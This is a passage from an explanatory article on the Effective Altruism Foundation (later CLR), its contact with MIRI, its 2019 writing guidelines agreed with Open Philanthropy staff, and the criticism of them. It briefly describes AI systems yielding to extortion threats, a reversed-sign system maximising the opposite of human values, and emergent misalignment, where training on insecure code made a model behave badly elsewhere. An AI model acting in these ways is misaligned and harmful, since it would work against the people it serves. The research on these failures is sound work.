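Surrogate goals are a proposal from EAF's circle for limiting that harm. The designers of an AI system give it an extra goal, such as preventing the creation of some harmless object, and make it respond to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against its original goals. An extortionist who would have threatened to torture people can now threaten to make the object instead. If he carries out the threat, nobody suffers. The balance is delicate, because if the system gives in to the new threats more readily than to the old ones, it invites extortion, and if it gives in less readily, the extortionist has reason to go back to threatening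 people.

Yudkowsky had a related concern and proposed that designers keep AI systems far, in the space of possible designs, from any system that would bring about outcomes worse than extinction. For example, a single reversed sign could turn a system that contains a complete description of human values into one that maximises their opposite. A system built for a limited task, without that description, could still fail and kill everyone, but it would be less likely to maximise the opposite of human values.

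Both ideas are meant to make the outcome less terrible if an AI project goes wrong, and a designer could use them together. Surrogate goals address deliberate threats by adding something to the system's goals. Yudkowsky's principle also covers accidents, and in this example it works by leaving something out.

### Contact between the two groups

Much of this common ground came from reading the same papers and forums rather than from working together. The clearest case of direct contact is a two-and-a-half-day workshop EAF held in May 2019, which MIRI staff attended. EAF reported that participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and thought attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These ratings don't show whether the workshop changed anyone's research. EAF also visited other research groups to interest them in its work, but did not name the groups.

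Sotala had earlier done work for MIRI. Oesterheld, who by then had left EAF and was at Carnegie Mellon University, later wrote a paper on bounded rationality with Demski and Vincent Conitzer. MIRI also endorsed Nick Beckstead's half of the 2019 guidelines. At the end of 2022, CLR reported "fruitful conversations" with people at MIRI and Open Philanthropy on subjects including decision theory and cooperation with distant agents.

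In the same report, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said he was glad that someone was doing CLR's job and that CLR occasionally made small amounts of progress. He said he would have endorsed it more strongly if it spent less effort on what seemed to him "obvious dead-ends", but he did not say which projects he meant.

### What MIRI and CLR work on now

MIRI has since moved away from the research that the two groups shared. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it had concluded was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it stopped supporting its team working on the theory of rational agents. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls on a general audience to support an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI's remaining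 researchers mostly study how governments could agree on such a halt and enforce it.

CLR remained a research organisation but changed its methods. In 2022 it began testing how language models reason about cooperation and conflict, and it was evaluating surrogate goals as one of several possible interventions. Niels Warncke of CLR was a lead author of a widely discussed 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated questions.

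Decision theory is now a smaller part of CLR's work. CLR's *Overview* of evidential cooperation in large worlds lists writing on the subject up to 2025, but describes the subject as "not currently one of our research priorities". Emery Cooper began the work on simulation-based programs, which appeared in 2025, while at CLR. Oesterheld continues to work on cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon, where in February 2026 he was a doctoral student and assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab.

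## What did the foundation agree with Open Philanthropy staff about writing on the long-term future?

In 2019 EAF and Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism, wrote a pair of guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future. EAF asked people who prioritise preventing suffering to avoid giving readers the idea that human extinction would be good. Beckstead asked people who prioritise preventing extinction to admit that the future could go badly even if humanity survives. Both documents circulated privately at first. Open Philanthropy granted EAF $1 million in July, the same month as Beckstead's text. In October a former FRI researcher publicly accused the two organisations of suppressing pessimistic views, and in December EAF decided to publish the guidelines.

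### Before the agreement

The Effective Altruism Foundation believed that the lack of collaboration before 2018 had reduced engagement with its research on s-risks. It had begun to share its work with other longtermist researchers in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*.

Each side had grounds for distrust. In a 2013 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)". Simon Knutsson (2019), a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked for FRI, complained that Ord and others did not give pessimistic views a fair hearing. He pointed to the Centre for Effective Altruism's syllabus for university teachers, whose unit on the far future listed seven texts, including three by the centre's trustees but none by a pessimist.

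Knutsson also recalled an earlier attempt at a settlement, though he was unsure of the details. Lukas Gloor of FRI and William MacAskill, another of the centre's trustees, discussed a common moral view for effective altruists that would give suffering perhaps two or three times the weight of happiness. Knutsson did not know whether they agreed on anything. With the invented numbers used earlier for projects A and B, a weight of three still makes the project against extinction worth more than twice the other, so MacAskill's side might have given up little in practice. The 2019 guidelines dealt only with what people wrote, not with their moral weights.

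### The beliefs that worried EAF

EAF drafted its guidelines in March 2019. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, were worried about people who hold three beliefs at once:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, whatever common sense or other people say.
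- One should take one's explicit goals literally and look for unconventional ways to achieve them.

Someone who believes all this might try to cause human extinction, or sabotage efforts to prevent it. EAF already discouraged the second belief, but could not be sure nobody would hold it. It regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism. It therefore wanted to do less to spread the first.

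To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a pessimistic essay reaches 100,000 people, one in 1,000 of them is a ruthless maximiser, and one in five of those maximisers takes ideas literally. That leaves 20 people. If the essay convinces a tenth of them that the future will be bad, two people will hold all three beliefs. If a milder essay convinces only a twentieth of them, one person will.

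A drawback in this example is that everyone else among the 100,000 also gets the milder essay. Writing it that way may still be worthwhile, because one person could do enormous harm. But EAF had no evidence on how much milder writing changes such people's minds, and it knew of no actual case of violence.

EAF had other reasons. It thought an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Even a reputation for favouring extinction could shut its researchers out of work on AI alignment and drive away donors and recruits. It also cited the general case for cooperating with people with other values, including Oesterheld's argument about distant civilisations. In return for careful writing, it expected joint research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors.

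### What each text asked of writers

Beckstead wrote his text in response to EAF's. The 3 July 2019 version of Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, lists five organisations as endorsers: MIRI, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality. Ord, MacAskill, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, endorsed it as individuals. EAF had also hoped to reach Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which is not on the list. Knutsson quotes a message that mentions the institute's "reservations".

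| | Vollmer and colleagues, for EAF | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People writing from a suffering-focused perspective | Organisations writing about longtermism and existential risk |
| Main request | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, not how bad the future could be overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering |
| Contested views | Include some of the best arguments against your position | State the assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
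| Suggested reading | Works defending the value of future lives, or optimism about the future | Four works on s-risks and suffering-focused priorities |
| Advice before publishing | Consider asking people with different views | For foundational works, consider asking someone who knows the s-risk perspective |
| If cooperation conflicts with truth | Side with honesty | Side with promoting the truth |
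| Violence | Reject it, and report people who advocate it | The same, in almost the same words |

EAF's requests covered blogs, talks, social media and scholarly publications. EAF encouraged writers to reconsider publishing anything that presented efforts to increase extinction risk as praiseworthy or suggested ways to increase it, though researchers could still share such work privately. On fundamental questions, EAF wanted writers to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the other side, and to mention where appropriate that effective altruists widely accept the opposing arguments. It also advised them to describe suffering graphically only where integral to the point, and to imagine their "least sophisticated reader" before publishing.

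Beckstead said a surviving civilisation could go wrong through bad cultural legacies, failures of AI alignment, conflict between AI systems, or a single dominant power with poor principles. He asked writers not to suggest that longtermism is only about extinction. He also wanted them to state certain assumptions, including that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist and that future lives will be good on average.

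One recommendation, bolded because it was especially important to EAF, was to discuss ways of preventing astronomical harms, such as approaches to alignment that aim first at reducing harm. Beckstead limited the recommendation to writers who were comfortable with the subject, found discussing it plausibly helpful, had a receptive audience and followed EAF's guidelines.

Both texts drew the line at severe and plainly wrongful violence, such as robbing a bank at gunpoint for charity. Stealing a laptop for charity did not cross it, because the theft is wrong but not violent. Beckstead left open whether an activist who breaks into a factory farm and severely injures a guard in self-defence would cross it. Discussing violence was not in itself grounds for exclusion from the community, but both texts asked readers to report serious discussion of it early.

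Both texts include clauses on honesty that limit their demands. EAF told writers that they need not endorse the views they cited and should use their own judgement about what to cite. Beckstead was more specific. He did not want anyone to cite work that did not deserve it, overstate an idea's plausibility or support proposals they found unpromising.

### The grant

Open Philanthropy granted EAF $1,000,000 over two years. At $500,000 a year, this was about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. Beckstead and his colleague Claire Zabel were the grant investigators. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy said it was "ambivalent" about EAF's work to date, though it felt unambiguously positive about some projects. It shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought such speculative work could be counterproductive without careful communication. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage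 EAF and other grantees in the field to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems".

Like Open Philanthropy, EAF linked the grant to the way it communicated. In its plans for 2020, EAF expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. Neither organization called the guidelines a condition of the grant.

### Knutsson's criticism

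In an essay published on 16 October 2019, Knutsson charged that the guidelines and the money together worked to keep pessimistic ideas about ethics and the future out of public view. He could support some parts of this charge much better than others.

The best evidence comes from the messages Knutsson quotes. On 18 July Stefan Torges, EAF's co-executive director, sent him both guidelines and called them a "coordinated effort". Torges accepted that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but in return he expected more widely read texts to take its perspective into account. EAF had already commented on key material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to its May workshop.

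Eight days later, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. In the paper, Knutsson discusses the objection that negative utilitarianism would require destroying the world, and argues that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem because it seems to require killing everyone if happier beings could take our place. He refused to make changes, and Torges did not pursue the matter. Within days Knutsson asked FRI to remove him from its website.

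In EAF's document, Vollmer and colleagues credit Beckstead with the examples about violence. The first work they suggest citing on ethical questions is his doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future. Other authors they suggest include Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman, all of whom endorsed Beckstead's guidelines.

The only source for other claims is Knutsson's account of conversations. He gathered from an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. He also gathered that Beckstead had been involved in the passages on pessimism, and that he himself could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. When he mentioned a philosophy professor's seminar on whether extinction might be good overall, Torges contacted the professor, but Knutsson does not know what Torges said.

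Knutsson's inference about motives is weaker still. He suspected that Beckstead and others exaggerated their fear of violence to spread their own moral views. He argued that if they were really worried about ideas that lead to killing, they would worry about utilitarianism too. The comparison is fair, since someone who expects a wonderful future could also talk himself into violence to secure it. But Beckstead did warn in his text that discussing cosmic stakes in consequentialist terms carries such risks, and he recommended writing about moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone. Knutsson's comparison is in any case poor evidence of insincerity, because people can honestly fear one kind of fanatic more than another.

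Knutsson did not claim conclusive proof for everything he raised, and he did not accuse anyone at EAF of malice. He said he had not asked the people he criticised for comment before publishing, partly because he feared for his safety. He suspected that EAF had softened its guidelines between July and September, but he had lost access to the July version and EAF would not share it.

When Knutsson (2019) then asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, its communications officer replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges first said he could not share further information, and later that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

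These refusals fit poorly with the openness both organisations professed, but they don't prove that there was a secret condition. Most likely, Open Philanthropy wanted EAF to communicate more carefully, and EAF already had its own reasons to do so, which the prospect of money strengthened. Funders often care how their grantees write, but grantees less often take such requests privately to academics they don't employ, and Knutsson's complaint about this was legitimate. The incidents he documents are requests that people could decline, and if anyone quietly gave up a subject to stay on good terms with a funder, there would be no message to quote.

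### Was the exchange lopsided?

A commenter on the EA Forum raised a different objection after reading EAF's December announcement. The commenter argued that classical utilitarians should already care about s-risks and so give up little by mentioning them, while people with suffering-focused views were being asked to undermine their own position. The commenter also doubted that Beckstead's text mentioned any specific suffering-focused theory.

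Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other co-executive director, answered that under both texts, writers should mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main arguments while representing their own views honestly. He thought balanced writing would persuade more effective altruists anyway, and established research on s-risks would help suffering-focused ethics more than one-sided advocacy. After reading both texts, the commenter conceded that the exchange might be fair, but still saw a difference in how each side treated the other's concerns.

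Beckstead asked writers to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers reject, which is a concession about ethics as well as facts. He did not ask them to present the best arguments for suffering-focused ethics, whereas EAF asked its side to present the best arguments against it. The exchange benefited people who mainly wanted more research on s-risks, but probably left those who mainly wanted to change people's values worse off.

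The commenter also asked about the policy's limits. Vollmer did not object to honest arguments that other work should come before preventing extinction, but considered advocacy of voluntary human extinction a harder case because it might inspire riskier writing.

Vollmer reported that feedback on the guidelines had been largely positive. This is only modest support, because the Effective Altruism Foundation admitted in the same announcement that it should have sought feedback more systematically and that some people in its network were dissatisfied. It also wished it had published the full guidelines sooner.

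### What happened after 2019

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, and Vollmer had mentioned that it might drop them. By then EAF had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and Vollmer had left its staff. CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* postponed the reassessment by a few months. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, CLR then talked to Open Philanthropy staff and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. CLR conceded that it had not given the review the resources it wanted, and planned a more thorough one for 2022. Its annual reviews for 2022 and 2025 do not mention the guidelines.

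The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) remained cautious after it stopped referring to the agreement. In 2019, EAF had recommended practical writing about s-risks as the safe alternative to pessimism. By its 2021 report, CLR thought that even making s-risks more salient could be harmful, so it left much of its research unpublished. A year later, it still limited its outreach and expected its community to keep growing slowly unless it found a suitable way to reach more people.

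The two groups stayed in contact. In 2020 CLR staff gave talks at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, among others. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, by then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a testimonial that CLR worked on the areas that seemed to him most important for reducing future suffering.

Open Philanthropy's funding of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is harder to trace. The 2019 grant covered two years, and by 2021 CLR depended mainly on other funders. CLR's report that year listed about $1,240,000 in grants from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a new non-profit that CLR staff advised. At the end of 2022, a shortfall forced CLR to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and it hoped to secure a grant from a large institutional funder. In October 2026, CLR listed Open Philanthropy, under both its old and new names, among its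 institutional donors. It gave no dates or amounts, so the entry may refer only to the 2019 grant.

People who wanted to argue openly for suffering-focused ethics could do so through the Center for Reducing Suffering, which promotes those views and also studies s-risks. This came close to the division of labour the EA Forum commenter had suggested, with EAF working on s-risks and a separate organisation promoting the moral views. The Center was on good terms with CLR. Its researcher Tobias Baumann wrote a 2020 article with CLR's David Althaus on the long-term risks from malevolent people, and sat on CLR's board in 2021 and 2022.

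Leading AI developers and longtermist groups now work on some subjects that matter for s-risks, though often for other reasons. The main focus for 2025 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to its *2025 Plans*, was building expertise and relationships with AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and AI safety institutes. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, published that November, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed up the research on emergent misalignment that CLR had contributed to. CLR studies malicious AI personas because it thinks they could lead to extreme suffering, but a company has ample reason to prevent them even if it never considers s-risks.

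In 2026, Forethought, a longtermist research group, plans to study how to improve the character of AI systems. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, Coefficient Giving has endorsed the group and recommends it to donors. Beckstead had asked longtermists to mention work on improving the future beyond preventing extinction, and research on AI character is an example, though an interest in it does not commit anyone to prioritizing s-risks.
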